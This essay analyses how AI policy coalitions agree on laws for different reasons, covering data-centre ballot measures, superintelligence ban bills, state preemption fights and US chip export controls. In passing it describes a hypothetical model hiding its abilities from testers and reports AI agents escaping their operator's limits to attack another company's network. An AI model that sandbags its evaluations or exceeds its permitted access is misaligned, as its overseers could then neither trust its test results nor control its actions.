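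The two sides also disagree about stability. For Rawls, citizens need assurance that others will keep to the shared principles, which they provide by arguing in terms everyone accepts. *The Fragility of Consensus* (Thrasher and Vallier, 2013) illustrates the problem with a game between two groups. If both comply with the principles, each gets 4. A group that pursues its own ends gets 3 whatever the other does, and a group that complies alone gets 2. If a group thinks the other will comply with probability *p*, complying is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above one half. Compliance can therefore collapse when the groups doubt each other, even if neither is selfish.

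Thrasher and Vallier argue that shared language is a poor way to remove this doubt. People can easily profess a commitment they don't have, and Rawls eventually allowed citizens to give religious and other private reasons too, as long as they offered public ones in due course. Listeners then can't easily tell who is committed. In experiments, letting people talk beforehand makes them more likely to cooperate, but the effect weakens over repeated rounds. Thrasher and Vallier prefer what they call a "choreographer", a social mechanism, such as a traffic light, that coordinates people's behaviour without their having to agree on why they follow it.

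Kogelmann and Stich, two other convergence theorists, think different reasons can provide assurance directly. Learning to argue in another group's terms takes effort, so a person who does it signals a willingness to cooperate. Rawls's defenders answer that assurance builds over many years and doesn't depend on what people say about each issue.

The fragility argument is a convincing case against relying on shared language alone to hold a diverse society together. It gives less support to the idea that coalitions are stable when their members have different reasons, because a choreographer (a rule or signal that coordinates people) only helps if people keep following it. For an AI law, the nearest equivalent is a clear rule with a deadline and a penalty. A company may fear looking careless if it alone reports its near-misses, but it can report them more comfortably when it knows its rivals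 must do the same.

### A unanimous vote with no majority reason

Even a stable coalition can have trouble explaining what its law is for. Suppose a legislature has three groups of 30 members, and each group accepts a different reason for a reporting law and rejects the other two.

| Group | Consumer protection is sufficient | Defence against cyberattack is sufficient | Early warning of loss of control is sufficient | Pass the law |
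|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer group | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Security group | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control group | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fails, 30–60 | Fails, 30–60 | Fails, 30–60 | Passes, 90–0 |

Each of the 90 legislators holds consistent views, but together they have unanimously passed a law while rejecting every reason for it. This is a version of the *discursive dilemma*, also known as the doctrinal paradox, in which majority votes on separate judgements can contradict one another.

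Conversely, most people can reject a law even when each premise it depends on has majority support. Suppose licensing makes sense only if AI capabilities keep rising fast, the rule is enforceable and no cheaper measure would work. If 20% of the public doubts each premise, and nobody doubts more than one, then each premise has 80% support but only 40% of people accept all three. A pollster who asked about the premises separately would find large majorities for each, even though most people think the law is unjustified.

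The difficulty for courts arises in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the law covers "serious safety incidents", and a developer discovers that a model under test has been hiding its abilities from its testers. Nobody has lost money and no network has come under attack. The control group would want a report, and the other two groups would think it unnecessary. A judge who looks for a purpose that most legislators shared won't find one. The judge could treat all three purposes as equally valid and require the report, although 60 of the 90 legislators would have voted against requiring it. Or the judge could follow how the majority would have voted and excuse the developer.

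Following the imagined vote can destroy the bargain, even though it seems more faithful to the legislature. Suppose each group values coverage of its own kind of incident at 5 units and counts coverage of each of the other two kinds as a burden of 1. The whole law is worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 units to every group, so they all vote for it. But coverage of any one kind would lose 60–30 in a separate vote. A court that settled each kind by an imagined vote would end up removing all three, leaving every group worse off than under the law it passed.

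Cases that concern two groups are easier. If an AI agent escaped its operator's limits and attacked another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the case would matter to both the security group and the control group, so it would win 60–30.

An agency has the same problem but more freedom. If security officials run it, they may design a reporting form with detailed questions about attacks and very little about consumers, without breaking any rule. The group that staffs the agency may decide most of what the legislature left open. Legislators can limit this by stating in the law that each purpose is enough on its own and by listing examples under each. Doing so reopens part of the argument they had avoided, which will break up some coalitions.

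### Bringing the AI camps together

In 2021, two AI governance researchers proposed that people focused on near-term harms from AI and people focused on longer-term dangers deliberately use incompletely theorized agreements. They limited this to cases where the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve and a shared practical problem needs urgent action. One of their examples was regulating AI tools that shape what people see and believe. The first group might support regulation to protect citizens from manipulation now, and the second to stop anyone from using AI to lock in their own values permanently.

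The two researchers drew on the history of other technologies. They thought a public feud between nanotechnologists in 2003 had reduced that field's political influence. By contrast, biologists agreed on standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and a community of experts opposed to missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence that unity brings influence. They are even weaker evidence that agreement based on different reasons does, because the biologists and the arms-control experts may have largely shared the same reasons.

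The two researchers acknowledged that such an agreement carries risks. It can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits and a new question may suddenly break it. It can also end a useful conversation too early, since two camps that settle on one policy might have found a better one if they had kept arguing. And a carelessly worded agreement may produce only a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without committing anyone to act. The researchers thought this would be the worst of both worlds, and recommended staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also admitted that the proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would dispute.

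Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, offered a more concrete list. They wrote for two camps that they called "doomers", who fear that AI will escape control, and "ethicists", who stress surveillance, poor working conditions and other existing harms. They warned that while the two camps fought each other, technology companies were winning the argument in Washington. They thought both could support six measures, "each for their own reasons":

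- More AI expertise in government, with better pay and faster hiring.
- Research on how to measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.
- Independent audits, perhaps supervised by a public board like the one that oversees financial auditors in the US.
- A public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate.
- Disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management.
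- Clear rules on who is liable when AI does harm.

Some of these agreements cover more of the practical details than others. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and an AI ethicist can want the same incident database and look up different entries in it. Measurement is harder to agree on, because money spent testing models for racial bias can't also be spent testing whether they can help build a weapon. On liability, Arnold and Toner find agreement only "in broad strokes" that developers of "unreasonably risky or harmful AI" should pay for the damage. This is the abstract kind of agreement Sunstein describes, and a court would have to decide what "unreasonably" means.

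*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) also found that the two camps support many of the same policies. It traces much of the conflict to one factual question, whether AI that nobody can control is a real possibility in the foreseeable future. How people answer that question affects which rules seem proportionate to them and even whether each camp believes the other is sincere. The paper adds that two camps are too few to describe the range of opinion.

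AI safety and AI ethics researchers still seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. More than 85% of the links between the two fields came from 5% of the papers. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, and people can support the same law without writing a paper together.

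In the more recent *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on more abstract goals. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people with meaningful agency, and enough international stability to build that way of living. These goals are so general that few people in any camp would object to either, and a legislator who accepts both still has little guidance on how to vote on a particular bill.

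### What the two rival forecasters agreed on

The most detailed agreement of this kind is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. The idea came from a two-day workshop that July, where Carlini, Larsen, Kapoor and others looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

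The essay has eleven points. The first five are about where AI is heading, and the other six bear on policy:

- Nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so people should fund research on it and treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons on their own.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, and should face independent audits. Whistleblowers need better protection.
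- Governments should build the expertise to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

All five agree that people need ways of controlling AI that work even if alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will help to manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but they expect the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think it extremely important to solve alignment first. Both views support spending on alignment and control research today. They would support different decisions if a company seemed able to contain an extremely capable model through monitoring but couldn't show that the model was aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept its release with good enough controls, while the other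 three would have reason to oppose it.

The rule against AI running critical systems is also compatible with two different beliefs about AI's future role. The rule applies only to "current" AI, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add in a footnote that it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown it to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who are more afraid of AI, are therefore more open than Narayanan and Kapoor to eventually putting it in charge.

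The warning about secret progress is easy to accept because it is conditional. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI that improves itself to cause an explosion in capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data. They can still agree that such an explosion would be bad if it happened in secret. They may disagree about how much to give up for openness about AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a further reason to want that openness, because all five think it is useful even if the explosion never comes.

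The Asterisk essay also rests on shared forecasts. All five writers thought that human-level AI, able to do virtually everything that top experts can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did when they wrote, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". This was a close call for Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, whose median dates for human-level AI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively.

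In mathematics, the forecast about science failed more than two years early. In October 2026 OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems, so someone who thinks independent discovery includes choosing the question could argue that the forecast hasn't failed. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so these results are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that contact with the real world will slow AI down.

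Most of the policy points don't depend on the forecast. Audits, whistleblower protection and government expertise are at least as useful if AI advances faster than all five expected. The rule about critical systems depends on whether people can trust AI, and a model can prove a theorem without being trustworthy. The warning about secret progress becomes more pressing, because a model that can make mathematical discoveries may be closer to doing AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself.

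Support for spreading AI through the economy depends more on the shared forecasts, mainly the one about human-level AI. All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached roughly human level, and that it would not be normal if it reached that level within the next decade. Faster progress would shorten the period in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen have reason to welcome AI's spread.

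The agreement on alignment was easier to reach while extremely capable systems seemed years away, though it doesn't logically depend on any date. Until such systems exist, the five can recommend research on both alignment and other controls without settling whether those other controls would be enough. But a regulator who has to approve or block such a system must answer that question.

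## Agreeing on the headline and disagreeing on the details

Each reason for a policy supports a particular version of it. Someone who wants incident reports in order to catch faulty products needs a law that covers every popular chatbot. Someone who wants early warning of loss of control needs one that covers a few developers' unreleased models. The two can agree that developers should report incidents without agreeing on why, which is called an incompletely theorized agreement. But their reasons support different rules about who the law should cover, how strict it should be, what counts as success and when it should end.

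### Limits on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They took the restrictive side in 40, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

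The measures behind the 40 seemingly uniform results differed a lot. Some limited the size of new facilities, some required public hearings and some banned construction, according to NPR's *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026). The most common approach was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, and some limits lasted only 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

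These details determine which data centres can be built. A 20-megawatt data centre would fall below the 25-megawatt cap. But if it evaporates 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, a commonly cited average, it uses about 228,000 gallons a day and exceeds the Kansas limit. A 200-megawatt centre that cools its chips without water would meet the Kansas limit but exceed the cap.

Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) also cites water depletion, air pollution and the complaint that companies build in Black communities without giving residents a say. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 55% of Ohio adults in an October poll opposed data centres in their communities, and that worries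 about electricity bills and the grid were equally common in the state's cities, suburbs and farming areas.

Asking what change would satisfy each of these people shows how far their reasons diverge.

| Reason for limiting data centres | A change that would satisfy it | Effect of that change on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Companies pay for their own power and grid connections | Makes it somewhat more expensive |
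| Water use | Recycled water, or cooling that needs none | Almost none |
| Air pollution | Clean power instead of gas turbines | Small where clean power is cheap |
| No say for residents | A public hearing or a local vote | Depends on the result |
| AI is advancing too fast | Less computing power in total, wherever it is | Slows it |

Amy Acton, who won Ohio's election for governor, supports a "conditional moratorium" under which companies would pay all utility costs and employ only union labour, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. Neither condition limits how much computing power a company can build.

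A change that satisfies one local objection can make another worse. National Law Review suggests that developers generate power on site, which helps keep the cost off residents' bills. But gas turbines pollute the air, which is one reason campaigners in Memphis fought a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Similarly, cooling without water addresses objections to water use but usually takes more electricity.

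Construction can also move to other states, as some analysts expect. Suppose 40 towns turn away 4 gigawatts of planned data centres, and companies build 90% of that capacity elsewhere. Each town gets what it wanted, but someone who wants to slow AI gets a reduction of only 0.4 gigawatts and may have nearly as much regret as if nobody had voted. That person still has a reason to vote for a local cap, since delays and higher costs may slow AI a little, but it would be a mistake to count the neighbours as allies on AI risk. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate concern about AI from concern about data centres.

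A national rule would stop companies from moving between states. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) open with warnings of catastrophe. The conditions for resuming construction cover safety, jobs, electricity costs, local communities and the environment, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*. A long list of conditions gives many groups a reason to support the bill, but it also makes the halt hard to end. Even if a resident who only wanted lower electricity bills got them, construction could not resume until Congress had also dealt with the dangers of advanced AI.

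### Halting advanced AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

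Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory thought both the request and the reasons given for it were wrong. Many wanted to alert regulators or the public, and others hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious. They worried about misinformation, job losses, weapons, the treatment of content moderators and the power of a few companies. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Very few mentioned the environment, which became a major part of the case against data centres three years later.

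Their remedies conflicted too. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to inspect OpenAI's data and training methods, but didn't want the company to stop its work. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that would leave research alone. James Koppel, a software engineer who fears extinction, thought that systems more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop at all, so no regulator could satisfy both him and Barto.

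The sample is small and leans towards MIT, and about three quarters of the people contacted didn't contribute. It still shows that signing the letter was poor evidence that someone supported a pause. This did the letter little harm, because people who had signed to attract attention got that attention without a pause.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is about thirty words long. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The introduction mentions several concerns, including lost jobs, lost civil liberties, threats to national security, and human extinction, so people could sign for very different reasons.

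The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had to go into more detail. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence, and for now other advanced AI |
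| When it would end | After six months | When there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, when a new federal department has safety rules and reviews |
| What it leaves open | How to compare the power of two systems | Who judges the consensus, who enforces the ban and how | What the new department's rules will require |

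Even the word "superintelligence" has different definitions in different texts. The 2025 statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, uses a much lower threshold, AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release three weeks later referred to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Someone who signed the statement could consistently reject either of Sanders and Casar's definitions.

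Supporters may also disagree about whether a ban should ever end. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will one day cure diseases, once scientists know how to control it, could sign the statement but would have reason to oppose a permanent ban.

The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, the bill would outlaw some of today's AI. Someone who wants an immediate pause may welcome that, but a signatory who only meant to stop a future technology never agreed to it.

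In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill could avoid the argument over creating a new federal department, but it would still have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the longer bill uses once without defining it.

### Blocking and building

Opponents of a measure can all vote no without agreeing on what should replace it, so people tend to assume that stopping a measure takes less agreement than writing one. The fight over state AI laws is a good test of that assumption.

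In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. Child-safety campaigners, consumer groups, people worried about catastrophe and state officials protecting their own powers all opposed the suspension. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The senators agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the suspension, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The opposition had also nearly split days earlier, when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee accepted a five-year version with exemptions for laws that protect children and performers' likenesses, before changing her mind. A well-chosen exemption can satisfy one member of a blocking coalition and leave the others without enough votes.

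Opponents also had to keep blocking. Supporters of state AI laws lost ground even without losing a vote in Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Colorado replaced its main AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, the White House called a Republican's bill on AI safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill failed in the state Senate.

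A House draft in June 2026 combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of the largest developers. It met the same kind of mixed opposition. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Tougher audits might have won over the safety group without addressing the other objections.

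The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would stop states from giving them new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors and their general laws. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

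A federal floor would give opponents of federal override much of what they wanted, but it would also require them to agree on which state laws count as stricter. Suppose federal law requires reports on ten kinds of incident within 72 hours, and a state requires reports on five of those kinds within 24 hours. A security official who needs fast warnings might call the state law more protective. A consumer lawyer might call the federal law more protective because the state law doesn't cover fraud.

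Two opponents of broad override want different things. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind the failed bill, wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that everyone on the panel, including the head of a technology trade group, agreed that AI needs greater oversight.

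Stopping any one bill takes less agreement than passing it. Opponents can vote no for different reasons, and because a federal bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, they need to win only once. But this advantage depends on being able to keep things as they are by saying no, as when senators delete a clause or a town refuses a building permit. Nobody can halt AI development that way, because companies are already doing it. A ban on superintelligence has to define what it covers and provide ways to find and punish those building it. Its supporters therefore need as much agreement on the details as the supporters of any other law, even though they may think of the ban as blocking something.

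### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies often support regulation too, for their own reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The Advocates' *Regulation Without Romance* quotes Yandle's argument that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group want it. The Baptists provide a public moral case, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics.

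The commercial side often gets the legal wording it wants. Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* lists coal power as one of Yandle's examples. Environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air, and power companies could have partly achieved this by burning low-sulphur coal from the western United States. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers. Federal rules in the late 1970s effectively made new plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This cleaned the air at a higher cost than necessary and protected the eastern mines.

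Critics think AI companies are doing something similar. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the leading firms, which then often write the rules. A licence that costs millions would be a nuisance to a large company but could put a small rival out of business. Yandle, writing in Reason, is especially suspicious of companies, consumer groups and officials working out AI rules together, which he expects to happen under the EU's AI Act. He thinks traditional regulation with fixed limits would at least not require companies to keep negotiating with their regulators and competitors.

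The charge has some force against licensing, but companies have often lobbied for weaker rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* notes that OpenAI pressed the EU not to classify its GPT models as "high risk". For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals over others. Some bills also spare small firms. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia's bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, so it seems unlikely to have kept out start-ups.

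A company can also profit from a rule it did nothing to bring about. According to National Law Review, local limits will probably make existing data centres more valuable, since their owners will face less new competition and may charge higher rents. Yet technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1 trying to defeat the measures, according to a group called Data Center Resistance.

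Even when a company helps to write a law, its motive doesn't make the law bad. It is better to apply the removal test to each clause and ask whether anyone else in the coalition would still want it without the company's reason. Consumer and safety groups would probably still want incident reporting. Few of them would want a clause that cancels stricter state laws, so they should ask what they are getting in return for it.

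Some critics think AI companies' warnings of extinction are self-serving. An essay in Flux suggests that talking about a hypothetical threat costs the companies much less than dealing with the harm they do now. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) argues that such warnings advertise how powerful the products are, and that Sanders fell for them. If the warnings are advertising, they have become risky for the companies, since the Sanders bill would halt the companies' most advanced work and threaten violators with up to 20 years in prison.

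### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Warnings can serve companies in the way the Flux essay suggests only if the warnings draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether they do in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, reported its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

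People were much more worried about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is somewhat reassuring for coalition-builders, because one camp's message doesn't seem to weaken the other's among the public.

The experiments don't settle whether the two concerns compete in politics. A survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, but a legislature has limited time and a research agency has a fixed budget. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of news coverage. Hoes hedged her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

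Talking about present harms may also be a better way to get people involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction might therefore recruit people by talking about those harms. But the recruits will want the version of the policy that their own reasons support. A parent who joins because chatbots are harming teenagers may be satisfied with an age limit and leave the campaign before it turns to superintelligence.

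## When a reason is lost or reversed: US controls on AI chips for China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls drew support from people who agree on little else in AI policy, including senators worried about China's armed forces and researchers worried about losing control of AI. Despite these different reasons for the controls, President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to Chinese companies. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip those companies could legally buy before.

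### Four reasons and two shared premises

The reason with the widest appeal is keeping American technology away from China's armed forces. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren said she hadn't come across any American in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the US (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

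Another reason is to keep a lead in AI. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the hearing, spoke of a global race that the country must not lose. *Back to the Future*, published by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes the Biden administration's aim as the widest possible lead. Some people who fear losing control of AI want the same lead for a different purpose, because a company far ahead of its Chinese rivals would have time to slow down and make its systems safe.

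The last reason is to avoid helping the Chinese government repress its own people. The Commerce Department mentioned human rights abuses when it announced the controls in 2022. The subject came up again at the December hearing, where senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the Uyghur genocide, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

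These reasons require the controls to do somewhat different things, and each has a premise of its own.

| Reason | What the controls have to do | A premise of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military uses | Keep useful chips, old or new, from the armed forces and their suppliers | Chips sold to Chinese companies reach the military |
| Keep a lead in AI | Slow the most advanced Chinese models | A lead in AI brings lasting power |
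| Gain time for safety work | Slow those models enough for American companies to pause | The companies would use the time for safety |
| Prevent repression | Keep chips out of surveillance systems, which may not need the newest ones | Better AI makes repression worse |

All four reasons also assume that denying China chips slows Chinese AI and that the US can enforce the rules. If either assumption is false, none of the four reasons holds.

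Enforcement has been patchy. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that smuggling supplied about 22% of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies got another 24% by renting chips in other countries, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Renting was legal, but it weakens the controls too. In 2025 the US had only eight export-control officers abroad to check where chips ended up. That December, one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to inspect a company's servers. Prosecutors allege that the company had sent the servers to China and that the officer saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines.

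It is harder to tell how much a shortage of chips slows Chinese AI. Independent analysts, including the research group Epoch AI, put China's best AI chips three to five years behind American ones, but its models are only months behind, according to Voice of America. Perhaps chips matter less than the controls' supporters think, or perhaps Chinese developers have kept up by using American chips. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt gives the use of American chips as part of the explanation. A recent study supports him with numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China, The Indian Express reports. The controls are a mistake if chips matter little, but they need better enforcement if Chinese developers depend on smuggled and rented American chips.

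Neither premise has to be completely true. Controls that stop half the chips may still slow Chinese developers, and a delay of a few months might satisfy someone who wants America to stay ahead. A delay that short would be much less useful to someone who wants American companies to have a year or two for safety work.

### From the H20 to the H200

The government has changed the rules repeatedly. The dates below come from Rhodium Group and from Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*.

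| Date | Change | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extend to chips designed to fall just under the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement | Tighter, once in force |
| April 2025 | Nvidia must get a licence to sell the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration decides not to enforce the worldwide requirement | Looser |
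| July 2025 | White House assures Nvidia that it will get H20 licences | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 | Looser |
| January 2026 | New rule sets the terms for those sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | New rule restricts renting, and exports to five more countries | Tighter |

Before January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to export chips like the H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case. Shipments to China can't exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers, and the chips must go through a US laboratory for testing, which lets the government charge a 25% tariff when they enter the United States, according to Financial Express. Sellers must also identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can check much of this once the chips are in China. They cite an estimate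 that the rule would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026.

Approvals soon came close to that figure. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and a similar chip from its competitor AMD. About 31% of them were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Alibaba denies any link to the military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear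 Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Far fewer chips reached mainland China. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In January, Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that H200s were not permitted, and the government had told technology companies to stop ordering them, according to *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. China later let some in under its own case-by-case licences, but most of the chips the US had licensed companies to buy had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China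 under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

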